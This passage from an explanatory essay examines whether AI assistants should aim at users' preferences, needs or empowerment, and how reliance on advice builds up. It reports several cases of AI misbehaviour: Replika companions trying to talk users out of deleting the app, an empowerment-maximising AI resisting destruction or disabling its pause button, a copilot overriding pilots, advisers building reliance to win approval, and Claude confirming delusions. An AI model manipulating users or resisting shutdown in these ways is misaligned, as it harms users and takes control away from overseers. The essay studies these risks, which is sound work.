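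The conditions can also conflict. While Daniel is learning to enjoy jazz, he wants to sleep and also wants to keep listening, so a strict limit on inner conflict would discourage aspiration. Correcting a false belief can greatly change someone's preferences, as Kanwal and Tran found with students, so it might exceed the limit on influence. The conditions require only that a system not make factual errors worse, so it could meet both this requirement and the limit on influence by saying nothing and leaving the person misinformed.

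Kanwal and Tran present the five conditions as one possible set and leave others to choose the limits and the baseline. They also accept that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements. For now, the conditions work better as a checklist than as a definition of legitimate change, and several would at least require developers to measure more than satisfaction.

### Changes that never happen

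Ammann also concludes that AI shouldn't block legitimate changes. She is especially concerned about "value collapse", an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. What people value guides what they notice. When a school sums up success in a grade average, students and teachers pay more attention to what the grades measure and less to things like curiosity. They then have fewer chances to discover that the grades leave out something they care about, so the narrow measure becomes harder to correct.

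Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect. A recruiter reading applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise she has been looking for the wrong things. If an AI system screens the applications by her existing criteria, she may never see that candidate, and the better it applies the criteria, the fewer surprises she gets. Likewise, an assistant that suggests hobbies based on what someone already values makes them less likely to find something quite new to value.

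Ammann argues that this would be a harm even if everybody were content. She compares it to a society that arbitrarily stops people from pursuing new interests, which most of us would call oppressive. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what matters.

The mechanism is plausible, but Ammann doesn't offer evidence of how often AI causes it. Explicit measures are also useful, since without grades it would be hard to compare a student's work in maths and history. An assistant needn't stick to a fixed list of values either. It could reserve some of its suggestions for things outside a person's usual tastes. Ammann herself thinks technology might help people develop their values.

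Blocked changes are hard to detect because the person affected doesn't know there is anything to complain about. A man whose assistant has kept him from ever hearing jazz doesn't miss it. He endorses his values and would find nothing troubling in how he came to hold them. A comparison with similar people who lack the assistant might reveal the loss, if their tastes kept developing while his didn't.

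### Don't all values come from outside?

Daniel would probably never have tried jazz without his friend. More generally, people take their values from parents, schools and friends, and often from employers and governments with interests of their own. If outside influence made a change illegitimate, hardly any value would be legitimate, and singling out AI would be odd.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* says that people can be autonomous without creating their values from nothing, as long as they can assess those values critically and change them if they see reason to. But people learn to think critically from others too, so a sceptic can ask why that ability should count as their own.

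It may be enough that people can use the ability against its source. A school can teach a child to argue so well that she rejects the school's politics. But the more the cult influences Elsa, the less able she is to question it. This difference is a matter of degree, and it does not depend on finding a self that nobody has influenced. Similarly, if Alice's assistant had encouraged her to discuss her new attitude with her doctor, she would have been better able to reject the assistant's influence. If it had learned to change the subject whenever she mentioned her doctor, she would have been less able to, even though it never told her anything false.

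## Are human needs a steadier target than preferences?

A year of soothing conversations may change how much Alice cares about her health, but it doesn't lower her blood pressure. If she needed treatment in January, she probably still needs it in December, even if she has become content. If the developers had scored her assistant on whether she got that treatment, it would have gained nothing by persuading her to stop caring.

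The main attraction of building AI around needs is that they may be a steadier target than preferences. A need here is something a person must have to avoid serious harm or live well, whether or not she wants it.

### Needing something without wanting it

Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, gives the example of a diabetic, who needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. A preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends on a person's beliefs and attitudes, while her need for clean water depends on her body and what the water does for it. Gough also takes up Bowles's objection to judging an institution by preferences it helped produce. The objection applies equally to judging Alice's assistant by preferences it helped shape, and needs could supply an independent standard.

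One objection is that people always need things for some purpose, and the purpose may be worthless. An arsonist needs a match, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. The political philosopher Brian Barry concluded that only the purposes matter. If he was right, needs are no steadier than the goals behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, David Wiggins replied that "need" also has a categorical sense, which already includes the purpose of avoiding harm. Nobody has to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. Wiggins held that the needs that matter morally are those that are bad to leave unmet, hard to change, and hard to meet with anything else.

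Much then depends on what counts as harm. Doyal and Gough (1991), in *Physical Health and Autonomy*, a chapter of *A Theory of Human Need*, define serious harm as a fundamental and sustained impairment of someone's ability to take part in society. If harm only meant feeling bad, a system could remove it by changing how people feel. They identify physical health and autonomy as the two basic needs people must meet to pursue any goals at all. They define autonomy as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it, which depends on mental health, understanding one's own culture, and having real opportunities to act.

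This approach suits people whose values change, because they have these needs both before and after the change. It also distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, though the two are identical in the formal model of Carroll and colleagues. Exercise is good for Diana's health, while a steady supply of conspiracy theories probably makes Bob less able to make informed choices. But while a system can use needs to decide what to protect, it can't use them to decide which of many decent lives someone should lead. Taylor, for example, is choosing between cooking and teaching and could meet both basic needs in either job.

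### Three lists and their evidence

The most familiar theory of needs is the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, first published in 1943. Gough rejects it as a guide to welfare because it describes what motivates people, and people may not be motivated to get what they need. Three other lists have been influential. The Chilean economist Max-Neef proposed nine needs in *Development and human needs*. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, has three. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, which are things a person is able to do or be.

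| List | What is on it | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Neef | Subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity, freedom | Mostly common sense and sensitivity to different cultures |
| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | Whether people in different cultures do worse when a need goes unmet |
| Nussbaum | Ten capabilities, including bodily integrity, practical reason, affiliation and play | Intuitions about a dignified life, revised in discussions across cultures |

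Max-Neef believes the needs on his list are the same in every culture and period, but admits there is too little evidence to be sure. He suspects the needs for identity and freedom appeared later in human evolution than the others. *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit* (2023) reports that people still use his model in many settings 35 years on, which suggests that it is useful but not that the list is right.

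Self-determination theory is easier to test, because psychologists can measure how far people's needs are met and compare this with their well-being. In an experiment reported in *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025), people's positive feelings increased more and their loneliness fell more when helping an AI agent met their need for competence or autonomy than when helping met neither need or when they gave no help.

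But this kind of evidence brings back the original problem. In this theory, competence includes feeling able to get results, and relatedness includes feeling cared for. If developers trained an assistant on answers to questionnaires about these feelings, they would reward it for making Alice feel capable and cared for, even if she could do no more than before and nobody cared for her.

Nussbaum's method relies on agreement instead. She starts with an idea of what human dignity requires and revises her list after discussions with others, including women's groups in India. Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, objects that she has not systematically tested it against the values and experiences of poor people. He also finds it incredible that a good relationship with animals and nature should rank equally with bodily integrity. But Gough is defending a rival list, which the philosopher Kate Soper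 called somewhat puritanical. It leaves out sexual relationships because some people live healthy, autonomous lives without them.

The lists overlap considerably. All three include something like autonomy and close relationships, and Gough finds such overlaps encouraging. But people agree more easily when the terms are vague. Soper's *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, argues that the more abstract a list is, the less it offends people who doubt that needs are universal, and the less it helps anyone make policy. Developers have the same difficulty. Nearly everyone would agree that Alice needs affection, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot can provide it.

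### Satisfiers, real and apparent

Max-Neef distinguishes a need from its satisfiers, the many things that people have or do to meet it. Food, for example, is a satisfier of the need for subsistence. He describes five types of satisfier, and an AI companion could belong to any of them:

| Type | What it does | Max-Neef's example | An AI companion would fit if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergic | Meets one need and helps to meet others | Educational games | a shy user practised conversation with it and then made friends |
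| Singular | Meets one need and leaves the rest alone | Insurance | it eased her loneliness and changed nothing else |
| Inhibiting | Meets one need in a way that obstructs others | An over-protective family | it gave her affection but left her no time for anyone else |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Creates a false sense of meeting a need | Status symbols | she felt close to someone but was as isolated as before |
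| Violator | Defeats the need it is meant to meet, and others too | An arms race | it turned her against the people who cared about her |

The same companion could be synergic for one user and inhibiting for another, and both might give it five stars. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to find out what had happened to each user's friendships, health and ability to manage without the companion. The warm chatbots in the month-long trial brought no detectable improvement in social health, so they look more like pseudo-satisfiers than synergic ones, though a month may be too short for the benefits to appear.

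The idea of a pseudo-satisfier assumes that people can be wrong about whether something has met their need. This makes needs a different target from satisfaction, but Max-Neef gives no general test for when people are wrong. His examples of pseudo-satisfiers include charity and "formal democracy", which many people would classify differently. Affection is especially difficult. A chatbot that only imitates caring can't meet this need if it requires someone who really cares, but a convincing imitation may be enough if people only need to feel cared for.

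Phone navigation is an easier case. It gets people to work, to their friends and to hospital, so it helps them take part in society. Suppose someone uses it for years and can no longer find her way across town without it. She has lost a skill, but while the phone works she isn't going without anything she needs, because one satisfier has replaced another. The loss becomes serious if her battery dies on the way to hospital. It might also matter if exploring the city used to meet her need for understanding.

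This suggests a partial answer to the question of which skills are worth keeping. A skill matters more if losing it could lead to serious harm and nothing else can reliably serve the same purpose.

### What changes when technology changes?

Max-Neef thinks needs, satisfiers and goods change at different speeds. Needs change with human evolution, satisfiers with history, and goods often with fashion. When people moved from paper maps to phones, they found a new way to get around, but their need to take part in society stayed the same.

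It is harder to call needs steady when a tool becomes unavoidable. Suppose the bus company stops printing timetables and everyone sends map pins instead of directions. Someone without a phone now struggles to get around, although neither her body nor her wishes have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people now regard internet access and central heating as needs, though they were once seen as wants. A sceptic might conclude that a need is just a desire that society now expects people to satisfy.

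The philosopher David Miller distinguishes basic needs, which people have in any society, from societal needs, which they must meet to live a minimally decent life in their own society. Food is a basic need, while literacy is a societal need in a technologically advanced country, where people objectively can't manage well without it. Nussbaum similarly treats literacy as the modern form of a more general capability. In both accounts, the underlying need stays the same, but more is required to meet it.

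For Alice, though, the increase matters as much as a new need would. Suppose her colleagues all start writing reports with AI, and her employer shortens the deadlines. She now needs an AI assistant to keep her job. So a company may be able to change what Alice needs just by influencing the people around her, whereas changing what she prefers requires influencing Alice herself. A study comparing colleagues with and without assistants would find a large benefit, partly because the product had made life harder for those who didn't use it.

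The standard for meeting a need can rise too. Gough explains that he and Doyal compare people's health and autonomy with the best levels any country has achieved, which in the late 1980s meant Sweden's. If AI made people in the leading country healthier, people elsewhere would fall further below the standard even if their own health stayed the same.

Even when a need and its standard stay fixed, someone has to work out what would meet it for a particular person. One person's need for recreation may call for music and another's for mountain walks. Gough sensibly wants decisions about how to meet needs to combine expert knowledge with the experience of the people concerned, but Alice's year with the assistant has partly shaped her view of what she needs. That influence matters little for insulin, since medical tests can show whether a diabetic needs it, but much more for affection, where her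 own account is a large part of the evidence.

### Conflicts within one person

Needs can also conflict with one another and with what people want at the moment. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should consider how a system and its user influence each other socially and emotionally. It warns of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get higher ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. For example, Replika's AI companions have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

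Kirk and colleagues use the needs from self-determination theory to describe three conflicts within a single user:

- **Competence.** Instant help is satisfying, but people may have to struggle with a task to get better at it. An assistant could deliberately make its help a little harder to get.
- **Autonomy.** An assistant can help someone choose when there is too much information. But people more readily accept advice from those they feel close to, so it becomes harder to tell which choices are really their own.
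- **Relatedness.** A companion can ease loneliness, but one that never disagrees may leave its user less able to handle people who do.

The three needs help identify what is at stake, but they don't determine how much frustration a person should accept today to gain a skill next year. Kirk and colleagues leave such questions open and call for research on real relationships between people and AI.

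Adding up the scores for different needs wouldn't settle the conflicts either. As Gough points out, more education is no help to someone who is starving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI companion raises a user's score for relatedness from 5 to 9 but lowers her score for autonomy from 6 to 3. Her total rises from 11 to 12, so a system that maximised the total would treat this as progress. A developer who required every score to stay at 5 or above would reject the change, but would have to justify choosing 5 as the minimum.

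Changing what people want can also change what they need. Harry Frankfurt argued that people can need something because they have a desire for it that they can't get rid of, such as an addiction, and that being denied it harms them. Kirk and colleagues report that some users have grieved when AI companion services shut down. A company that made people this dependent could truthfully say that they needed its product. A needs-based score would therefore have to exclude needs that the system itself created, which again requires a no-AI baseline.

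### Who decides what someone needs?

Researchers who call for "needs-aware AI" want developers to define and measure needs when they design systems. They admit that neither scholars nor the wider public agree on what a need is, and that health care alone has at least five interpretations of the word. The choice of definition matters because one in use treats a need as the measured gap between someone's current state and the state she desires. A system could close that gap by getting her to desire less, which a focus on needs was supposed to prevent.

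A definition of needs based on harm avoids this problem but can seem paternalistic. The philosopher James Griffin imagined scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. The equipment would meet a need, because it serves their health, while the extension would only satisfy a desire. Yet it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment.

A needs-based assistant might also have an incentive to manipulate people. If its developers scored it on Alice's blood pressure, it could raise its score by frightening her into eating salad. Treating autonomy as a need makes such manipulation count as a harm, but it doesn't show how to weigh that harm against a stroke.

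Defenders of needs reply that people can help decide what they need, and that others can offer them the means to meet a need without forcing them to use it. Nussbaum's theory builds in the second idea, since its goal for adults is that they be able to do something, whether or not they choose to do it. Someone who is fasting may be as hungry as someone who is starving, but she can choose to eat. Gough concedes that his own theory underplays this distinction, and that the distinction would help answer the charge of paternalism. Respecting people's choices doesn't require keeping every option open. When a village gets clean water for the first time, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has to keep the polluted well open so that the villagers can choose between them.

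Needs still rule out some kinds of influence that a system trained on preferences might learn to exert. Alice's assistant shouldn't talk her out of necessary treatment, cut her off from other people or leave her unable to make decisions, even if she would thank it afterwards. These limits would still allow it to order the burger.

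## Can AI aim at people's power to choose instead?

People's needs don't determine which of many decent lives they should lead, and one proposal is to leave that choice to them. If nobody knows what Alice will want next year, her assistant could help her become able to do more things and let her choose among them later. In a 2022 forum post, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that AI could help people gain wealth, health and knowledge without learning their values in detail, because these help with almost any long-term goal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, also calls for assistants that support people's empowerment, because training on short-term satisfaction may undermine it.

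### Measuring power in bits

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment as the most information that someone's actions can carry about what happens later. If A stands for a person's next few actions and S′ for the state of the world after them, her empowerment is

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H(S′) is our uncertainty, in bits, about how the world will turn out, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. The difference between them, the mutual information, is how much we learn about the outcome from knowing her actions. The maximum runs over all the ways she could choose her actions.

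Suppose Alice can walk to four places: her office, the clinic, the park and her sister's house. Her choice of direction determines where she arrives, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) is highest when she is equally likely to go to each place, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With eight places it would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she instead boarded a bus whose driver picked one of the four places at random, she could still end up at any of them, but her empowerment would be zero.

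The measure doesn't depend on where Alice wants to go. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that the behavior that gives the maximum is not the agent's actual behavior. Alice has 2 bits of empowerment even if she visits her sister every day. An assistant scored on her present empowerment would therefore gain nothing just by changing her tastes, unlike the system that converted Bob.

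### When Alice changes and the town doesn't

Suppose Alice forgets the way to the clinic. If we count only the places she knows how to reach, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If she learns to drive and can reach eight places, it rises to 3 bits. The town is the same in both cases. An assistant that changes what Alice can do therefore also changes the number its developers use to judge it.

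This is partly an advantage, since the assistant would have a reason to teach her to drive, and the score would fall if she lost a skill, which a satisfaction rating might not show. But an assistant that drove Alice to all eight places would also give her 3 bits. She could then forget every route she knew, and her score would stay at 3 bits as long as the assistant kept working, but would be zero without it. The formula doesn't specify whether to measure her power with or without the assistant, and the difference grows as she relies on it more.

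Taken literally, the definition gives Alice as much power after she forgets the route as before, because the maximum covers every sequence of steps her legs could take, including the ones that lead to the clinic. In a more extreme example from Cannell, some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by the literal definition you already have that wealth. To get a sensible answer, developers need a model of what people know and would think of doing, and that model goes out of date as people change.

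Kanwal and Tran add that developers can't judge empowerment by looking only at the outside world, because a system's behaviour also affects people's beliefs and preferences. If Alice's assistant convinced her that the clinic was useless, the route would still be open to her, but she might never consider taking it.

### An assistant that stops at the decision

Most experiments on empowering people have used simple games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix.

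Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. They built their training examples in four steps:

1. They took a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. A language model estimated how likely each possible length of the real continuation was, given the code so far.
3. They kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.
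4. They trained the assistant to write that much and no more.

The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so a person gains little influence by typing it. The method needs no ratings, and nobody has to work out what the programmer wants. But predictability gives only a rough upper limit on influence. An odd variable name, for example, is hard to predict but doesn't change what the program does.

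In a study, 18 people each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant had the new training. The other was the same model without it, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Fourteen people said they would rather use the assistant with the new training. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

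The largest gain came from tests with simulated programmers. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the human on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with the new assistants than with assistants trained to continue the code for a fixed number of tokens. But Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistants had learned from the programmer they were helping, and real people may be harder to predict. The new assistants also did better when a different model played the human, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend entirely on training with Gemma's programs.

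These results are good evidence that an assistant can be more useful when it leaves decisions to people. They are weaker evidence of empowerment, because Ellis and colleagues never tested whether the 18 people could do more afterwards, with or without the assistant. The main finding from real users is that they preferred this assistant, but empowerment was supposed to replace preference as evidence.

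### Power over things that matter

A person can have a lot of influence over things nobody cares about. If a phone offers Alice 1,024 wallpapers, choosing among them gives her 10 bits of empowerment, far more than the 2 bits she gets from being able to reach her office, the clinic, the park and her sister. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer this kind of influence to an arrangement that lets a person reach every goal she might have. A commenter on Cannell's post imagined a worse case. An AI makes someone sit at a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe, so she has enormous influence but no way to steer it.

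Heitzig and Potham therefore count goals. They proposed their measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and reworked it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI starts with a long list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, it estimates C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced somewhat if reaching it would take a long time. Her power is

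I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers every goal on the list and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. If Alice is sure to reach any of four places she tries for, she has 2 bits, as before. If each attempt works only half the time, she has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The estimates of C(g) allow for people's mistakes. In one of their examples, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who tends to pick the option she wants but is more likely to slip when there are more alternatives. For one level of reliability, the formulas give these results:

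| Options offered | Chance she gets the one she wants | Empowerment (Klyubin) | Power (Heitzig and Potham) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.3 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 100 | 7% | 6.6 bits | −1.0 bits |

An AI maximising empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while one using the second measure would stop at about six. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case the person had made a mistake.

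To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that strongly favours those with least. In its simplest form, it is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), summed over everyone.

If two people have 1 bit of power each, their total is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total stays below 0 however powerful the other becomes. No gain for one person can therefore make up for taking away the other's last choice between two options. The method combines power over time and across possible futures in a similar way, so the AI avoids gambles and large swings in power. The AI also maximises the result only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one, because the measure may leave out something important.

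They have tested little of this in practice. In the 2025 version, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way.

### Does the measure let people change?

Heitzig and Potham's AI doesn't try to learn what anyone currently wants, so its information doesn't go out of date when a person's goal changes. The 2025 version assumes that goals may change at any moment. But the AI needs a model of what a person would do to pursue each goal, and its designers must supply it.

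The model can account for change in people. In the 2026 version, people's behaviour can depend on the AI's past actions, because these helped produce the situation people are in. The 2025 version also lets people choose more or less reliably in different situations, which gives the AI a reason to put them in situations where they choose well. Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to teach people useful skills, though they haven't shown this formally.

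So if Alice forgets a route, the measure can record the loss, provided the model correctly predicts how using the assistant affects her memory. The experiments on skills show how hard that is to predict, even for doctors and programmers. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, leading the AI into "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

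Another difficulty is that the measure depends on how goals are listed. If the list includes 40 restaurants as separate goals but only one goal of being close to her sister, restaurants get far more weight. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Nobody then has to write the list by hand, but someone still has to decide how finely the model distinguishes one state from another.

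Some of the behaviour they predict is also worrying. If false beliefs about one another would help people cooperate, the AI might encourage those beliefs. It would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently remove the power that its help gave them. The more power people would lose without its help, the more reason it would have to disable the pause button too. An AI that made people dependent on it could therefore create its own reason to resist being switched off. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume it might break down at any time, which would count against plans that leave people unable to manage without it.

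### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's power may take power from somebody else. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might reserve all the best meeting rooms, leaving the rest of the team with nowhere to meet.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in simulated 5 × 5 grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that could block the way. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant:

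| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that maximised empowerment did no worse than the others in the first two rows and much better in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants inferring a goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The empowerment calculation already modelled the bystander as moving randomly, so the assistants using it had less reason to intervene.

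Yang and colleagues measure disempowerment against a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. They count this as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. But compared with having no assistant, the bystander may have lost nothing. The simulated people also followed fixed strategies, so the bystander couldn't learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it.

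Training the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where serving only the user had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula would also protect the bystander, but with either approach somebody must decide how much one person should give up for another.

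### Do people always want more power?

Alice first asked her assistant to refuse any later order for unhealthy food. She wanted one fewer option, so an assistant that maximised her options over the next hour would have rejected her request.

Cannell answers that an assistant looking far enough ahead should keep Alice off burgers, because good health will let her do more for decades. He argues that many other apparent sacrifices are exchanges of one kind of power for another. Tourists who shut themselves in a submarine, for instance, give up money and freedom but come back with a story that may improve their social standing. But a determined defender of this view can find some hidden gain behind almost any choice, as with Stigler and Becker's stable tastes.

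Parfit's young socialist is a harder case. He wants to sign a document that gives his estates to the peasants and prevents him from taking them back. An AI that maximised his power would stop him from signing. One that applied Heitzig and Potham's formula to everyone might help him sign, but for the peasants' sake rather than because he had chosen to. In the forum debate, the most serious case was someone who decides after a very long life that she wants to die. Cannell accepts that an AI maximising her empowerment would object, and thinks that an ideal AI would prevent suicide anyway. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the right choice.

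A 2020 experiment by Du and colleagues shows the problem on a smaller scale. Their AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When its training gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it tended to override the pilot and hover, since a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. Cannell blames the settings and the short horizon, arguing that over a longer one, a pilot with limited fuel and a life to return to would keep more options by landing. The copilot helped at other settings. But a developer can't tell which settings are too high unless she knows that people want to land, and empowerment was appealing because she wouldn't need to know what they wanted.

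The same problem arises with money. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that an AI that aims only to make him powerful would oppose his spending that power and would prefer him to save for ever. Cannell largely concedes this, which explains the "almost" in his title. He suggests that AI systems should learn people's short-term preferences and use empowerment only for the long term. That seems sensible, but it brings back the feedback loop for everyday decisions, including what Alice has for dinner. Heitzig and Potham offer a different partial answer. Their measure counts the goals people can reach, so they argue that an AI that never let people carry out irreversible decisions would leave them with less power. The AI may delay such a decision, but it should eventually obey.

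Steiner also feared that the AI would persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake. He compared people's different goals to rivers that run into the same ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from. Cannell replied that an AI far more capable than its user would do better to earn money for the user than to turn him into a miser, and that it has no reason to change the user's long-term goals, because power helps achieve them whatever they are.

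The reply is right about power at a single moment, since Klyubin's definition doesn't depend on what people want. But an AI that also counts next year's power has to consider what its user will do in the meantime. Steiner will have more money next year if he loses interest in spending it, however much the AI earns for him. Cannell admits that such an AI might want to make people more patient, though he thinks this would leave most of their values intact.

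The version of empowerment that Ellis and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use creates a more direct incentive to change people's behavior. Klyubin's maximum is hard to compute, so they replace it with "effective empowerment", the information carried by what a person actually does. If Alice goes to her sister's house every day, her actions carry no information because they are predictable. Her effective empowerment is 0 bits, although she could walk to any of four places. It would rise to 2 bits if she visited all four equally often. An assistant trained on this measure would have a reason to get her to visit the other three more, even if her sister's house was where she most wanted to be.

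## Can people lose control while free to ignore the advice?

An assistant that only gives advice seems to leave people in control. If Alice's assistant recommends the burger, she can still order the salad. Partly for this reason, some AI safety researchers have proposed keeping powerful systems "boxed", so that they can answer questions but can't act in the world themselves.

People can be free to ignore each piece of advice and still get into the habit of following it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows them turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but more of her behaviour now follows the advice.

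### How reliance builds up

Oberman's model represents reliance as a number ε between 0 and 1. In each round, the person does what the adviser says with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

ε(t + 1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)).

Here δ is the fraction of reliance that fades in each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's message increases reliance. A flattering message might have a high η, and a plain answer an η of zero. The factor 1 − ε is there because an adviser can only gain influence over behaviour that doesn't already follow the advice.

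Suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and Alice starts with no reliance. Her reliance is 0.10 after one round, 0.185 after two and about 0.54 after ten. It levels off at η/(η + δ), or two thirds, where each round adds as much as it removes. Reliance fades more slowly than it grew, so if the adviser stopped building it after ten rounds, it would still be 0.32 ten rounds later.

As reliance rises, Alice can guarantee less for herself. Oberman measures her power by the best result she can secure whatever the adviser says. Suppose a salad is worth 1 to her and a burger 0, and she would always choose salad on her own. The worst possible adviser would recommend the burger every time, so with reliance ε she can guarantee herself an average of only 1 − ε per meal, or one salad in three when ε is two thirds. Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what a person can guarantee, whatever her goal,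 provided the adviser can recommend anything she might have done anyway.

The guarantee weakens even if the assistant is kind. If it always recommends salad, Alice eats salad every day and loses nothing in practice, but she would have little protection if an update changed its advice. Oberman borrows this idea from republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it.

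Oberman describes the model as a caricature, and it leaves out several things that matter for Alice:

- Reliance never depends on whether the advice is good. A real person would probably trust the assistant less after a week of unwanted burgers.
- People either follow the advice or ignore it. They can't use it to form a plan of their own, as a driver might if she guessed from an odd turn that there was traffic ahead and took a third route.
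- People's skills stay the same. If Alice also forgot how to choose a meal, she would lose more than the model predicts.
- People's wants stay the same too. Oberman leaves changes in what people want for future work, so the model covers only half of what a long relationship with an adviser might change.

Some evidence also suggests that reliance doesn't build up in the same way for every kind of advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) studied everyday moral dilemmas. People seemed to decide whether to defer one answer at a time, rather than based on the AI's past performance. Absurd reasons may have made its recommendations less persuasive, but good reasons made them no more persuasive than giving no reasons at all.

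### When building reliance pays

Oberman next considers an adviser that developers reward for winning users' approval. Oberman assumes people who already rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it gets less approval now but raises approval in every later round.

In the main numerical example, such a message costs 0.1 points of approval. If Alice starts with no reliance, it raises her reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in each later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before, and reliance doesn't fade during a session but returns to zero at the end. For a message sent in the first round, the formulas give:

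| Length of session | Approval lost now | Approval gained later |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 16 rounds | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| No limit | 0.100 | 0.190 |

The best strategy is therefore to build no reliance in sessions of 15 rounds and some in sessions of 16. This difference can arise even if the developers keep the same scoring rule. As in Bob's case, the best policy depends on the horizon, but here nobody's preferences have to change.

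The switch at 16 rounds has little effect, since the adviser sends just one reliance-building message and reliance reaches only 1%. The effects are larger in long relationships. With no limit on the session, the same adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47%. If the adviser discounted each round by only 1%, it would continue until reliance reached about 90%. A developer who checked the system at launch would find that nobody relied on it yet and that no single message could have much effect.

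### What people hand over to Claude

These results depend on approval rising with reliance, and real conversations offer some indirect evidence about that. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

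| Potential for | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
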